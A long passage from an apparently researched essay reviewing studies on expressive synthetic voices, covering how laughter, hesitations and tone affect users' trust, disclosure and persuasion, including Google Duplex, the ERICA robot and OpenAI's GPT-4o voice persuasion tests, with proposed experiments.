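A direct test would vary both the voice and the accuracy of the answers. Researchers could have one text model answer 20 factual questions, then put a serious mistake in five of the answers. The same synthetic speaker would read every answer in a flat voice to one group and in an expressive voice to another, at the same speed and volume. A third group would read the answers as text, which would help separate the effect of expressiveness from the difficulty of listening.

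Participants would answer each question themselves, receive the assistant's answer and then decide whether to change their own. They would earn a bonus for every correct final answer, so that trusting a wrong one cost them something. The researchers would then work out:

discrimination = share of correct answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

To measure reliance, researchers should count only the questions on which the participant first disagreed with the assistant. Otherwise, people who already knew the answer would seem to be following the assistant.

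If the expressive voice changed neither the share of right answers people followed nor the share of wrong ones, sceptics would be right about reliance. If it mainly led people to follow more wrong answers, that would support the view that it makes them less cautious. If it mainly led them to follow more right answers, perhaps because they listened more closely, supporters would have the better case. A similar rise in both would mean that the voice increased reliance without improving judgment.

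The researchers should also ask participants how many of the 20 answers they think were right. The true number is 15, so anyone who says 19 has overestimated the assistant. These estimates would show whether the expressive voice had made people think the assistant was more accurate than it was, which a rating from 1 to 7 can't show.

Participants should be able to look up any answer, but doing so should take a little time. This would test the original worry that people stop checking when a voice sounds trustworthy. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and did worse. Cohn and colleagues asked people whether they would check, but counting actual checks would be better.

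One session may not be enough, because people can learn from an assistant's mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that a long conversation gives people more evidence of an adviser's competence but also exposes them to more rhetoric and emotional language. Researchers don't yet know how well people adjust their trust over repeated, natural conversations. They could therefore tell half of the participants after each question whether the assistant had been right. If those who heard the expressive voice took longer to stop following a bad assistant, this would extend the investment game's result to factual advice.

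The experiment could also include a voice that sounds less certain when the answer is less likely to be right. Listeners treat a confident tone as a sign that a speaker means what they say, and this voice would make tone a better guide to accuracy. If people followed fewer of the voice's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, that would be good evidence for expressive voices.

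## What laughter and hesitation in a synthetic voice do

Laughs and hesitations are easier to test than a warm tone, because an experimenter can cut them out of a recording without changing the rest of the speech. They are also riskier to use, because a laugh in the wrong place can sound cruel, while a slightly too cheerful voice may only be annoying.

### What a laugh does in conversation

Most laughter has nothing to do with jokes. *Robert Provine* (Scott, Cai and Billing, 2022) reviews Provine's research on laughter, which he studied by watching people in everyday life. He found that people often laugh after remarks that aren't meant to be funny, and that the person laughing is usually the speaker. People laugh to show or seek affection, agreement and understanding, and they laugh far more in company than alone. Laughter is also contagious, especially between people who know each other.

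According to *Emotion in languaging*, the conversation analyst Gail Jefferson showed that speakers laugh to indicate that laughter is appropriate, and stop sooner if the listener doesn't join in. People laugh about five times in ten minutes of conversation, by the estimate in *Neuroanatomy of Shared Conversational Laughter in Neurodegenerative Disease*, so a voice assistant that never laughs may often fail to join in when a user's laugh invites it to.

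The same laugh can be friendly or hostile. In *Social Context Disambiguates the Interpretation of Laughter*, Curran, McKeown and colleagues (2018) imagine James and Robin arguing in front of a group. James makes a witty remark that exposes the flaw in Robin's argument, and the group laughs. James hears appreciation, while Robin hears derision in the same sound. Similarly, an assistant's recorded chuckle would probably sound warm to someone who has just laughed about putting salt in their coffee, but mocking to someone who has said flatly that they failed their driving test again.

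Curran and colleagues tested how much the choice of laugh matters by editing videos of two friends talking. They replaced the listener's laugh with another from the same conversation, then asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how confident they were that the exchange was genuine. In the larger experiment, with 404 people, exchanges that originally had a strong laugh scored 6.76 unedited and 6.75 with a different strong laugh. When a strong laugh replaced a weak one, the score fell to 5.60.

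Context mattered less for weak laughs, which scored about 5.1 in the same experiment whether they followed the original remark or one that had drawn a strong laugh. But people doubted even the real exchanges that contained a weak laugh, so a small laugh may not be the safer choice for developers. All the clips came from one pair of friends, and the results may differ for other people's laughs.

However, listeners can learn something from the sound of a laugh alone. Szameitat, Szameitat and Wildgruber (2022), in *Vocal Expression of Affective States in Spontaneous Laughter*, played 381 laughs without any context to 159 people, who could distinguish joyful laughter, laughter from tickling and schadenfreude (pleasure at someone's misfortune) better than chance. Other listeners rated the schadenfreude laughs as dominant and as negative towards the person hearing them. Designers of a voice assistant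 therefore have to choose the right kind of laugh as well as the right moment for it.

### A robot that laughs along

In *Can a robot laugh with you?*, Inoue, Lala and Kawahara (2022) built a system that makes both choices for ERICA, a humanlike robot. Recognising a joke is difficult for a machine, so the system waits for the user to laugh and then decides whether to join in, based only on the sound of the laugh.

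The researchers trained the system on 82 speed-dating conversations between men from their university and the robot ERICA. Four amateur actresses took turns speaking for ERICA from another room, so the system learned from their laughs.

The system works in three steps:

1. **It detects a laugh.** A neural network checks whether each stretch of the user's speech ends in laughter. It caught 87.6% of the laughs, and 78.2% of the sounds it identified as laughs really were.
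2. **It decides whether to join in.** A simpler statistical model uses the pitch, loudness and other acoustic features of the user's laugh. Adding the user's words did not improve its predictions.
3. **It chooses a laugh.** If the user's laugh has the right pitch and loudness, the system replies with a "mirthful" laugh, which expresses amusement. Otherwise it gives a quieter "social" laugh, of the kind people use to keep a conversation going. It plays a recording of the chosen type.

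Deciding whether to join in was much the hardest step. After excluding very short laughs and laughs that were themselves responses, Inoue and colleagues had 1,657 examples. The actresses had joined in within two seconds on only 268 of them, or 16%. The researchers scored the model with a standard measure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's laughs that matched an actress's laugh, and recall is the share of the actresses' laughs that the model predicted. The model's precision was 21.2% and its recall 53.4%, giving an F1 of 30.3%, compared with 16.2% for random guessing. By F1, the model was hardly better than a system that laughed every time, which would have a precision of 16.2%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 28%.

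That may be too harsh, because an actress's silence doesn't prove that a laugh would have been wrong, so Inoue and colleagues also asked listeners. They recorded four conversations in which ERICA listened to a man talk for a few minutes, then edited the recordings to make a version with no laughs and one with a social laugh every time. At least 30 people heard the original and both edited versions of each conversation and rated them from 1 to 7.

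| Average rating | System chooses when and how to laugh | No laughs | Social laugh every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.61 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Naturalness | 4.01 | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Human likeness | 4.36 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Understanding | 4.39 | 3.92 | 4.24 |

The results varied widely between conversations, which the averages don't show. In the first, the system scored higher on all four ratings than the robot that always laughed, but did no better than silence. In the third, always laughing scored significantly higher for empathy than the system, at 4.93 against 4.30. The system did best in the longest conversation, where the man laughed 12 times, the robot joined in seven times, and the system beat silence on every rating.

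The ratings of understanding are the most worrying result. ERICA understood the men equally well in all three versions, since only the laughs differed, yet in two of the four conversations people thought it understood significantly more when it laughed than when it stayed silent. The laughter led listeners to credit a machine with an ability it hadn't shown, a small example of what people fear from humanlike voices. However, the listeners were overhearing someone else's conversation, and they might have been less impressed if they had been talking to ERICA themselves.

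Even Inoue felt as if their hearts had connected when ERICA first laughed along, he recalled in a comment published by Kyoto University (2022). He added that the system reproduces only a small, superficial part of human laughter.

Sometimes a synthetic voice should not laugh along with the user. *I Know Your Feelings Before You Do* (2023) describes a demonstration in which a robot stayed silent when the user laughed only to relieve embarrassment. An assistant would also need to avoid laughing with someone who laughs nervously while admitting that they have already taken ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets.

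### Laughter in newer systems

Today's speech-to-speech models could in principle do all of this in one network, but tests suggest they still struggle. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) used 237 clips from real video calls, some involving laughter, to test voice systems that can also see the user. The systems often missed non-verbal cues. Those that generate speech first and then use it to animate a face responded 2.8 to 3.5 seconds later than people did. That would be too late to count as shared laughter in Inoue and colleagues' study, which allowed two seconds.

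A model may also misjudge whether a laugh is sincere. Robophilosophy's *Authentic and Non-Authentic Laughter* reports an experiment in which OpenAI's models classified most laughter as genuine, while Google's Gemini models did so less often. Several models did better than chance, but an assistant that treats every laugh as amusement will sometimes laugh in response to people who are only being polite.

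A synthetic voice may also laugh at its own mistakes. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg studied people using voice assistants at home and found that they laughed when the assistant misunderstood them or said something unexpected. They shared the laugh with others in the room and almost never with the assistant, so it would have been intruding if it had laughed too.

Producing a convincing laugh is a separate problem. Xue, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The NVVSpeech Challenge 2026*, compared systems that recognise or generate non-verbal sounds and found trade-offs in both tasks. Systems that recognised these sounds better could make more mistakes with the words, and systems that generated clearer speech could have poorer sound quality. Breaths and gasps remained hard to recognise. Mai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *NVMOS*, note that evaluations usually check whether a synthesiser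 produced the right sound in the right place, not how good the sound was. *NVV-SuperBench* (2026) does ask listeners to rate naturalness, quality and the effect of the sound, but these ratings don't measure whether a laugh makes people more trusting.

### Google's "um"

In human conversation, hesitations such as "uh" and "um" can usefully show a listener that the speaker hasn't finished, but *What makes a good pause?* (2023) cautions that it is unclear to what extent people produce them for that purpose.

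Google added hesitation sounds to Duplex, an automated system that telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) says that an "um" could show that the system was still processing, and that users found conversations with these sounds more natural. When Duplex had to reply very quickly, it used a rougher method and usually sounded more hesitant, as a person might after only half understanding a question. Those hesitations reflected how sure Duplex was, but Google also added hesitations where the software joined very different snippets of sound, which had nothing to do with its certainty.

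When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording of a Duplex call in May 2018, many people focused on the fact that the receptionist had no idea the caller was a machine. Critics said that robots shouldn't try to trick people. Google soon told BuzzFeed News, in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, that the product would have disclosure built in.

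Google kept the "ums", however. In KQED's *Google's New Phone Assistant Sounds Eerily Human. Is That a Good Thing?*, a reporter playing a restaurant host heard Duplex introduce itself as an automated booking service and then say, "Um, can I book a table for Saturday?" Scott Huffman, a Google vice president, said that restaurants had been more likely to hang up on a robotic voice, and that a human-sounding one, with its "ums" and "ahs", signalled that the call wasn't a scam.

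Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* took the view that, once Duplex announced itself, nobody needed to worry about deception. Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University was less sure, and told KQED that some people might not grasp what the announcement meant. Banafa's worry seems reasonable. A busy host may miss one sentence at the start of a call, and every "um" after it suggests a person. (Several jurisdictions now have rules about telling people that they are talking to an AI.)

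Huffman's evidence is interesting because hanging up is behaviour rather than a questionnaire answer. But Google compared a robotic voice with a humanlike one, so the hang-ups don't show how much of the difference was due to the "ums".

The signal that reassured restaurants can also help a fraudster. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) asked people to judge voices in telephone scams. Participants took "um", pauses, stuttering and breathing as signs of a human, and some found very clear speech suspicious. Breathing is perhaps the hardest of these sounds to justify in a synthetic voice, because software doesn't need to breathe, whereas an "um" can at least cover a real delay.

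### Does "um" make a machine seem less competent?

Hesitations can make a synthetic voice sound less sure. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) reviews experiments in which listeners thought a question-answering system was less certain when it paused and used fillers such as "um". In another experiment, speech sounded most confident without fillers and least confident with one in the middle of a sentence.

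Hesitation could be valuable because someone who hears "um, I think that's fine" after asking about ibuprofen may be more likely to check than someone who hears "that's fine". But a model that has learnt to say "um" because people say it might hesitate over a correct answer and state a wrong one fluently.

Sounding uncertain doesn't necessarily make a machine seem less competent, either. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people play a game in which they and a synthetic voice took turns naming and identifying pictures. The voice began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for 26 participants and spoke fluently for the other 30. Both groups rated the voice's competence and dependability before and after the game.

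The two voices had similar ratings beforehand. Afterwards, the fluent voice's rating had fallen significantly, but the hesitant voice's hadn't. So the "ums" prevented disappointment more than they impressed people. Perhaps hesitating before naming a picture made the voice seem to be thinking about it. The hesitant voice didn't seem significantly more humanlike, which doesn't fit well with the theory that an "um" works by making listeners imagine a person. But with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

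Neither result shows that an "um" makes a machine seem honest. People in the scam study described hesitations as "genuine", but they were deciding whether a voice was human, not whether the caller was telling the truth.

### When humanlike sounds backfire

A synthetic laugh fails most obviously when people can't tell what prompted it. Amazon's Alexa once began laughing at people for no apparent reason. Amazon explained that the assistant sometimes mistook other speech for the command "Alexa, laugh", according to Popular Science's *Alexa should laugh more, not less, because people prefer social robots*. The company changed the command to "Alexa, can you laugh?" and had the assistant say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing, which gave people a reason for the laugh.

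Even a laugh that follows the user's own can make a robot seem less natural. In the first of Inoue and colleagues' conversations, the robot scored 3.20 for naturalness when it laughed every time the user did, compared with 3.98 when it didn't laugh at all.

A second explanation for failure is the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at something that is almost but not quite human. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) cites research in which nearly human speech with subtle irregularities caused discomfort or distrust. In the scam study, by contrast, people took irregularities as signs of a human speaker, perhaps because the irregularities were of a different kind. People often say "um" but rarely stress the wrong syllable of their own name or start a laugh at full volume and cut it off.

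It is also unclear how much eeriness affects trust in a voice. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews experiments on eeriness and trust, but one of them, for example, showed 362 people Instagram posts by a virtual influencer. That study measured trust only indirectly, through questions such as whether people intended to follow her, and it couldn't test the effect of a badly timed laugh because the posts were photographs with captions.

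### From seeming friendly to changing decisions

Most of these researchers measured how empathetic, natural, humanlike or competent a machine seemed to people. Jacka and colleagues came closest to measuring trust, with a rating of dependability. Few researchers have tested whether a laugh changes what people decide.

In *Laughter use by virtual agents increases task success*, Ludusan and Wagner (2025) had people observe an estate agent showing a flat to a client, and varied whether the agent laughed and whether it was human or virtual. People were more likely to recommend the flat when the virtual agent laughed. Laughter adds no information about the flat, so this is some evidence that it can persuade. But the observers risked nothing by recommending the flat, and somebody about to sign a lease might focus more on its condition.

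The laughter didn't have the expected benefit when the agent was human. Ludusan and Wagner think the laughter sounded unnatural, and that people forgive this more readily in a machine. If so, the uncanny valley may be less of a problem for synthetic laughter than it appears, and a voice assistant wouldn't need a perfect laugh to influence people.

None of these experiments measured disclosure. Depending on its timing, a chuckle might encourage someone to finish an embarrassing story or make them regret starting it, but apparently nobody has tested either effect.

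## Do people reveal more when they speak to a machine?

Suppose people ask a voice assistant about ibuprofen, and it asks how much they drink, because alcohol makes the drug more likely to cause stomach bleeding. One person says, "Oh, you know, the odd glass of wine, mostly when friends come round." Another types "most nights", which reveals more in two words than the first person did in 13. A third person might feel comfortable with the assistant and still lie to it.

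Researchers who study disclosure may measure how much people say, how many sensitive facts they reveal, or how willing they feel to open up. People clearly say more when they speak than when they type. Speaking has a less certain effect on the other two measures, and people often reveal more sensitive facts when they type.

### More words, but not more secrets

*Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews by an AI moderator in which people spoke their answers, typed them or chose between the two. Spoken answers had 236% more words than typed ones but only 28% more themes, so they used about 2.6 times as many words per theme. People in all three groups reported being about equally willing to open up, and 55% of participants would rather type, for comfort and privacy.

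Valli is head of research at Glaut, the company whose interview software the study used, according to the conference abstract *Static Online Surveys vs AI-Moderated Interviews*. Glaut benefits if spoken interviews look richer, though the finding that most people prefer typing doesn't help the company. Extra themes also aren't necessarily personal. Someone talking about breakfast cereal may mention its price, box and taste without revealing anything sensitive.

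People can also reveal a lot in very few words. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to a human or an automated interviewer, by voice or by text message. The questions covered topics such as sexual partners and marijuana. Those who texted answered each question with a single character or a number, yet disclosed more sensitive information than those who spoke, whether the interviewer was human or automated. Survey researchers usually assume that the more embarrassing answer is more likely to be true, because few people invent embarrassing facts about themselves.

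People may reveal more by text than by voice for several reasons. Bystanders can overhear a spoken answer more easily than they can read a text. People who are texting also have more time to decide what to admit, and they don't hear the interviewer react.

However, in Schroeder and Schroeder's experiment with the chatbot Cleverbot, people who spoke to it were willing to give it more personal information and access to their phones than people who typed. Perhaps speaking makes people less careful. But agreeing to share your location with an app is different from telling it how many people you have slept with, so the two results may not conflict.

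Speaking to an AI can also bring out things that a questionnaire misses. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) describes a study of employees at a consulting firm, who rated their work on a form and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, the employee rated a theme favourably and later voiced a substantial concern about it. Even then, employees softened and limited their criticism. The study didn't include a typed interview, so the follow-up questions may have mattered more than the speech.

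### Less fear of being judged

The best-known explanation for why people confide in machines is that they expect a machine not to judge them. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested this with an animated interviewer that asked people about their lives and about symptoms such as poor sleep. It nodded and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that." The researchers told some participants that software controlled the interviewer, and others that a person in the next room did. They also varied whether software or a person was actually in control, independently of what they told participants.

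The analysis included 77 people who believed they were talking to software and 77 who believed a person was in control. The first group scored lower on questionnaires about fear of being judged (16.54 against 18.61) and trying to make a good impression (56.29 against 59.76). Whether a person was really in control made no detectable difference to either score. The paper reports the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4.

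Participants were alone in the room in both cases, so Gratch and colleagues attribute the difference to whether they believed somebody was listening and judging them at that moment. One participant who thought the interviewer was automated said that "a human being would be judgmental".

These questionnaires don't measure what people disclosed, but the journal version of the study comes closer to doing so. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people who thought they were speaking only to a computer disclosed information more openly. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

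The conference paper also left out 85 of its 239 recruits, including those who hadn't believed what they were told about the interviewer. Excluding disbelievers makes sense in a study of belief, but it means the two groups were no longer entirely random.

Fear of judgment also seems to affect ordinary surveys. O'Connor (2026), in *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?*, describes a British survey from 2024 in which 14% of workers interviewed face to face said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% of those who answered online. When the British innovation agency Nesta tried AI interviewers, some people found them less judgmental than a human, while those who distrusted AI tended to give short answers.

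A machine may also collect more information because it interviews more consistently, even if people are no more candid with it. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The AI's interviews were more consistent, which was associated with collecting more information relevant to hiring, and its applicants were 12% more likely to receive an offer.

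### Why a humanlike voice might make people more guarded

If people confide in a machine because it can't judge them, a voice that makes it seem human could make them less open. Someone who admits to drinking most nights and then hears a small sigh may feel judged, even if they know software produced it. Gratch and colleagues raise this possibility and cite a study in which people's efforts to look good increased over time with an animated character but decreased with a text system.

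But people may also need some warmth before they confide in anyone. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, found that soldiers back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of trauma to an animated interviewer than on an anonymous form. Neither the interview nor the form went on the soldiers' military record, so the researchers attribute the difference to the interviewer's rapport with them. The interviewer also asked follow-up questions, though, which may explain some of the difference. In a second, larger group, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

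*Does Voice Matter?* (Couper, Singer and Tourangeau, 2004) tested the effect of a humanlike voice more directly, in a telephone experiment that asked 1,396 people in Michigan about sensitive topics. Some spoke to a live interviewer, and the rest pressed keys to answer a recorded human voice or one of two synthetic voices. Listeners rated how human these voices sounded on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the recording 3.93, the better synthetic voice 2.97 and the more mechanical one 2.37.

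| Share who admitted to | Live interviewer | Recorded human voice | Humanlike synthetic voice | Mechanical synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking several times a week or more | 13.5% | 16.4% | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Ever smoking marijuana | 26.1% | 31.2% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| Buying or renting pornographic videos in the past year | 4.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 9.8% |

People admitted more to the automated system than to a live interviewer, but how human the automated voice sounded made no significant difference. That counts against the worry that a humanlike voice brings back the fear of judgment. However, with about 330 people per voice, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more on the marijuana question. They also used recordings that read out questions and couldn't react to answers, so they didn't test the effect of reactions such as a sigh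 after a confession.

Couper and colleagues included people who had recently declared bankruptcy so that they could check some answers. Among those who answered the question, 90% admitted the bankruptcy to the automated system and 80% to a live interviewer. But more people skipped the question with the automated system, and the difference disappeared when the researchers counted skipped questions as denials. An automated voice may therefore make it easier both to skip a question and to answer it truthfully.

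### Speaking to people and typing to machines

Marketing research offers another reason to doubt that giving a chatbot a voice encourages customers to confide in it. In the second of three experiments in *Text vs. Voice*, Iglesias and Packard (2023) asked 205 students to imagine that a doctor's assistant needed to ask them very personal questions. The students rated how likely they were to answer, from 1 to 7.

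| | Human assistant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 5.81 | 4.50 |
| Text | 4.86 | 5.75 |

The students preferred to talk to a person and type to an AI. Iglesias and Packard think people see text as a machine's natural way of communicating, so an AI that speaks seems to be imitating someone. A third experiment supported this explanation for text. Students thought texting was more authentic for an AI than for a human, and this partly explained why they were more willing to answer the AI.

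Fear of judgment doesn't explain these results well. Students reported about as much embarrassment with the AI as with the human, and their preferences hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for embarrassment. If Iglesias and Packard are right, a more humanlike voice should make people less willing to confide in an AI, because it imitates a person more closely.

But the students may simply have disliked the AI's voice. An actress voiced the human assistant, while the AI used a Google Translate voice that the researchers describe as moderately machine-like. A current expressive voice might have scored higher. The students also heard only a greeting and never had to answer a personal question.

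### Does a warmer voice draw out more?

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 vary how expressive a voice is and measure what people disclose. The largest is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an "engaging" voice. The trial was mainly about loneliness and dependence, but a language model also scored how much information, thought and feeling each user disclosed.

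People disclosed more by text than with either voice. They shared more information and thoughts with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but no more feelings, and they used emotional words at least as often with the neutral voice. This is surprising, since the engaging voice was designed to be emotional. It may be because the engaging voice led to more small talk.

The trial can't show that the sound of the engaging voice made people disclose more, because the instructions that made it expressive also changed its words. The engaging voice gave empathetic responses in about 43% of its messages, compared with 29% for the neutral voice. The text chatbot gave them most often, at 47%, and also talked about itself more than users of the voice versions did. People may have opened up more by text because the chatbot's replies were more empathetic, or in response to what it told them about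 itself.

People may reveal slightly more when a machine makes small sounds of attention. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) tested about 60 people with a basic robot, one that gave short listening responses suited to the speaker's mood, or one that also used active listening. The median score for disclosing feelings was 1.44 with the first robot, 1.62 with the second and 1.76 with the third. The groups didn't differ significantly overall, although a test for a steady increase across them was just significant. Active listening also changes what a robot says, so only the second robot comes close to testing the effect of sounds like GPT-Live's "mhmm".

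Warmth might also be the wrong aim if it makes an assistant feel like an acquaintance. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot presented itself as either a stranger or someone familiar. When it asked about emotional matters in the first session, people were more comfortable if it had presented itself as a stranger. People sometimes tell a stranger what they wouldn't tell a colleague, because they don't expect to see the stranger again. But the study measured comfort, not what people disclosed, and didn't test differences in voice.

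An older experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the voice. *Effects of ACASI Voice Choice and Voice Persona* (DiLoreto, Dykema and colleagues, 2015) analysed 631 interviews with Californian teenagers in foster care. A computer showed them questions about subjects such as crime, abuse and suicidal thoughts, and read these aloud through headphones in an empathetic human voice, a professional human voice or a synthetic voice. The wording was the same for all three.

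When teenagers could choose, only 3.4% picked the synthetic voice, but the voice made little difference to what they reported. Girls who heard the empathetic voice reported being victims of crime or violence somewhat more often. Boys who heard either the empathetic or the synthetic voice were more likely to say they weren't entirely heterosexual, so warmth can't easily explain that result. With nine topics and many comparisons between groups, a few differences would probably appear by chance. The teenagers could also read the questions and switch the sound off, which would weaken any effect of the voice.

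### What a recording gives away apart from the words

All these comparisons may underestimate how much people reveal by speaking, because they measure disclosure from answers or transcripts. A recording can also contain an accent, a cough, slurred speech, a child crying or a partner's voice in the next room. Slurred speech, for example, may suggest that someone drinks more than the "odd glass" they admit to.

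Schober and colleagues point out that speech always has pitch and timing, which can convey a speaker's emotions and intentions even when the speaker tries to hide them. People who text can leave such cues out, because they have to add them deliberately, with an emoji or capital letters, for example.

Developers increasingly want assistants to use this information. *Hear2Act* (2026) tests assistants on 480 scenarios, each in two versions. In one, the user says what the assistant needs to know, and in the other, the assistant must infer it from the user's tone and act on it.

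Controlling what people say doesn't fully protect their privacy. *Collecting Prosody in the Wild* (2026) describes a way to study everyday speech by having volunteers read set sentences into their phones. The phone extracts measurements of the sound, and the recording never leaves it. Even so, according to the paper, researchers don't fully understand which personal attributes someone could infer from those measurements, and it is hard to explain to volunteers what the measurements contain. So most users of a voice assistant can hardly be expected to know what the sound of their voice reveals.

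Users may not count what their voice reveals as disclosure, because they don't decide to sound tired in the way they decide whether to mention their drinking. They can reread a message before sending it, but they rarely hear their own voice as others do. Voice products can strengthen this impression by showing a transcript, which looks like a complete record of what the user revealed but leaves out the tone. A user who deletes an embarrassing sentence from the transcript might also wrongly assume that the recording has been deleted too.

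### An experiment to separate expressiveness from speech

To find out whether expressiveness itself increases disclosure, researchers would have to vary the assistant's voice separately from the way people answer. An assistant could ask three groups the same questions, one in text, one in a flat voice and one in an expressive voice. Half of each group would speak their answers and the other half would type them. Participants would all sit alone in a quiet room and know that the assistant was an AI and who would see their answers. The assistant's acknowledgments would be worded the same in every group, so that the expressive voice didn't also come with kinder words.

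The researchers would need to know the truth about at least one embarrassing fact. They could first give participants a quiz, ask them not to look up the answers and record who did so anyway. Later the assistant would ask whether they had looked anything up. For each group, the researchers would calculate:

disclosure rate = people who admit looking up answers ÷ people who really did

They would count people who skip the question as not admitting it, and also report them separately. They would measure, as separate outcomes, the number of words, the intimacy of answers to other questions, willingness to open up, and fear of being judged.

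Detecting a small effect would require a large study. If about 30% of people who had looked up answers admitted it, detecting a difference of six percentage points would take roughly 930 such people for each version of the assistant. In the Michigan survey, results from live and automated interviewers differed by about that much on questions about marijuana.

If people admitted more to the expressive voice than to the flat one, whether they spoke or typed, the cause would be expressiveness. If people who spoke admitted more than people who typed, with either voice, the cause would be speaking. If the expressive voice made people talk longer and feel more comfortable but not admit more, companies could no longer treat long, friendly conversations as evidence of candour.

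If participants had spoken, the researchers could afterwards show them what software inferred from their voices and ask which of those things they had meant to reveal.

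## Does voice change opinions and choices?

Someone who admits to a voice assistant that they drink most nights might then hear it suggest cutting down or recommend a particular painkiller. Whether they follow the suggestion depends partly on the words. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots can be very persuasive in writing. Van Zant and Berger found that tone also matters a little, but they studied human speakers.

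Researchers have compared synthetic voices with human voices, with other synthetic voices and with text, and these comparisons measure different things. For instance, an AI voice might persuade fewer people than a human voice but more than the same words on a screen.

### OpenAI's test in 2024

For its 2024 safety report, OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was. The more than 3,800 participants all lived in US states where three election forecasters agreed that the Senate race was safe, presumably so that the experiment couldn't affect a close result. Some listened to an audio clip by the AI or a human, and others talked with one of them. OpenAI then measured how far participants' preference between the parties had shifted in a hypothetical vote.

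The AI clips changed opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and conversations with the AI changed them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI published these ratios without the size of the opinion shifts, so the human effect could have been large or tiny.

The effect had almost disappeared a week later, when OpenAI measured it at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. The debriefing, in which participants heard clips supporting the opposing side, can't explain the decline because it came after the second survey.

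OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as medium, just over the threshold. OpenAI used different methods for the two, so the lower rating for voice isn't evidence that people are warier of it. The text test compared AI articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, and the AI did better in three of 12 comparisons, though not overall. Nobody in the voice test read the same arguments as text, so the results don't show whether the voice made GPT-4o more or less persuasive.

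OpenAI's outside testers got the model to repeat conspiracy theories aloud. They worried that false information might be more persuasive in speech, especially if someone told the model to speak emotively. OpenAI's published results don't compare emotive delivery with plain delivery, so they can't show whether emotive delivery makes false information more persuasive.

The test is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 GPT-4o was less persuasive in conversation than a person, but by 2026 AI was beating champion debaters in writing. A voice interface that uses a newer model's arguments would probably do better than 65%, even if its voice were no more persuasive than GPT-4o's.

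### AI phone calls about politics

Busby and colleagues (2026), in *The Sound of Persuasion*, ran an even larger experiment, in which about 4,300 people talked by phone to a lifelike AI agent that tried to change their view on a political topic. The agent always had the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave it a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. The effect of a voice's gender is hard to isolate with human speakers, because men and women also tend to argue differently.

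The voice's gender had no detectable overall effect on how persuasive the agent was. If about half of the participants heard each voice, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, so any overall advantage is probably very small. However, female voices were less persuasive when the agent took positions that clash with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not.

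An overall result can easily hide a penalty like this. If a female voice lost two points on a quarter of the topics and nothing on the rest, its average loss would be half a point, and even a sample of 4,300 people might be too small to detect that.

The penalty suggests that voice matters as well as content, since the agents worked from the same prompt. But the agents may still have said different things, because people may have argued back differently when they heard a woman's voice. The experiment also varied who seemed to be speaking, not how expressively they spoke.

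*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* comes closer to comparing speech with text. People discussed claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, which argued against their initial leaning for four turns. One group of 24 spoke to it, and another group of 32 typed. Both groups changed their minds more than people who had discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

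The researchers compared each group with those people but didn't compare the groups with each other. With groups this small, a direct comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than the effect Van Zant and Berger's speakers achieved. GPT-5 also received only a transcript of what people said, so it couldn't respond to their tone.

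Participants in the study gave their opinion after every turn, and this method may prove more useful than the study's result. In one analysis of their answers, 44 people barely changed their minds, while 40 shifted a lot early on and then moved partly back. If a voice influences people mainly through first impressions, its effect might be largest after the first reply and weaker by the fourth. An experimenter who asked only at the end could miss it.

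### From 27% to 82%

The most dramatic figures come from *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of synthetic speech in Mandarin. In the study, 36 people used a website that imitated a voice shopping service and a question-answering service. A female voice spoke in a neutral, authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain tone.

In one of the question-answering tasks, participants chose between pieces of information. A particular false one was picked by 27.2% of those who heard a neutral voice and 81.8% of those who heard an emotional voice.

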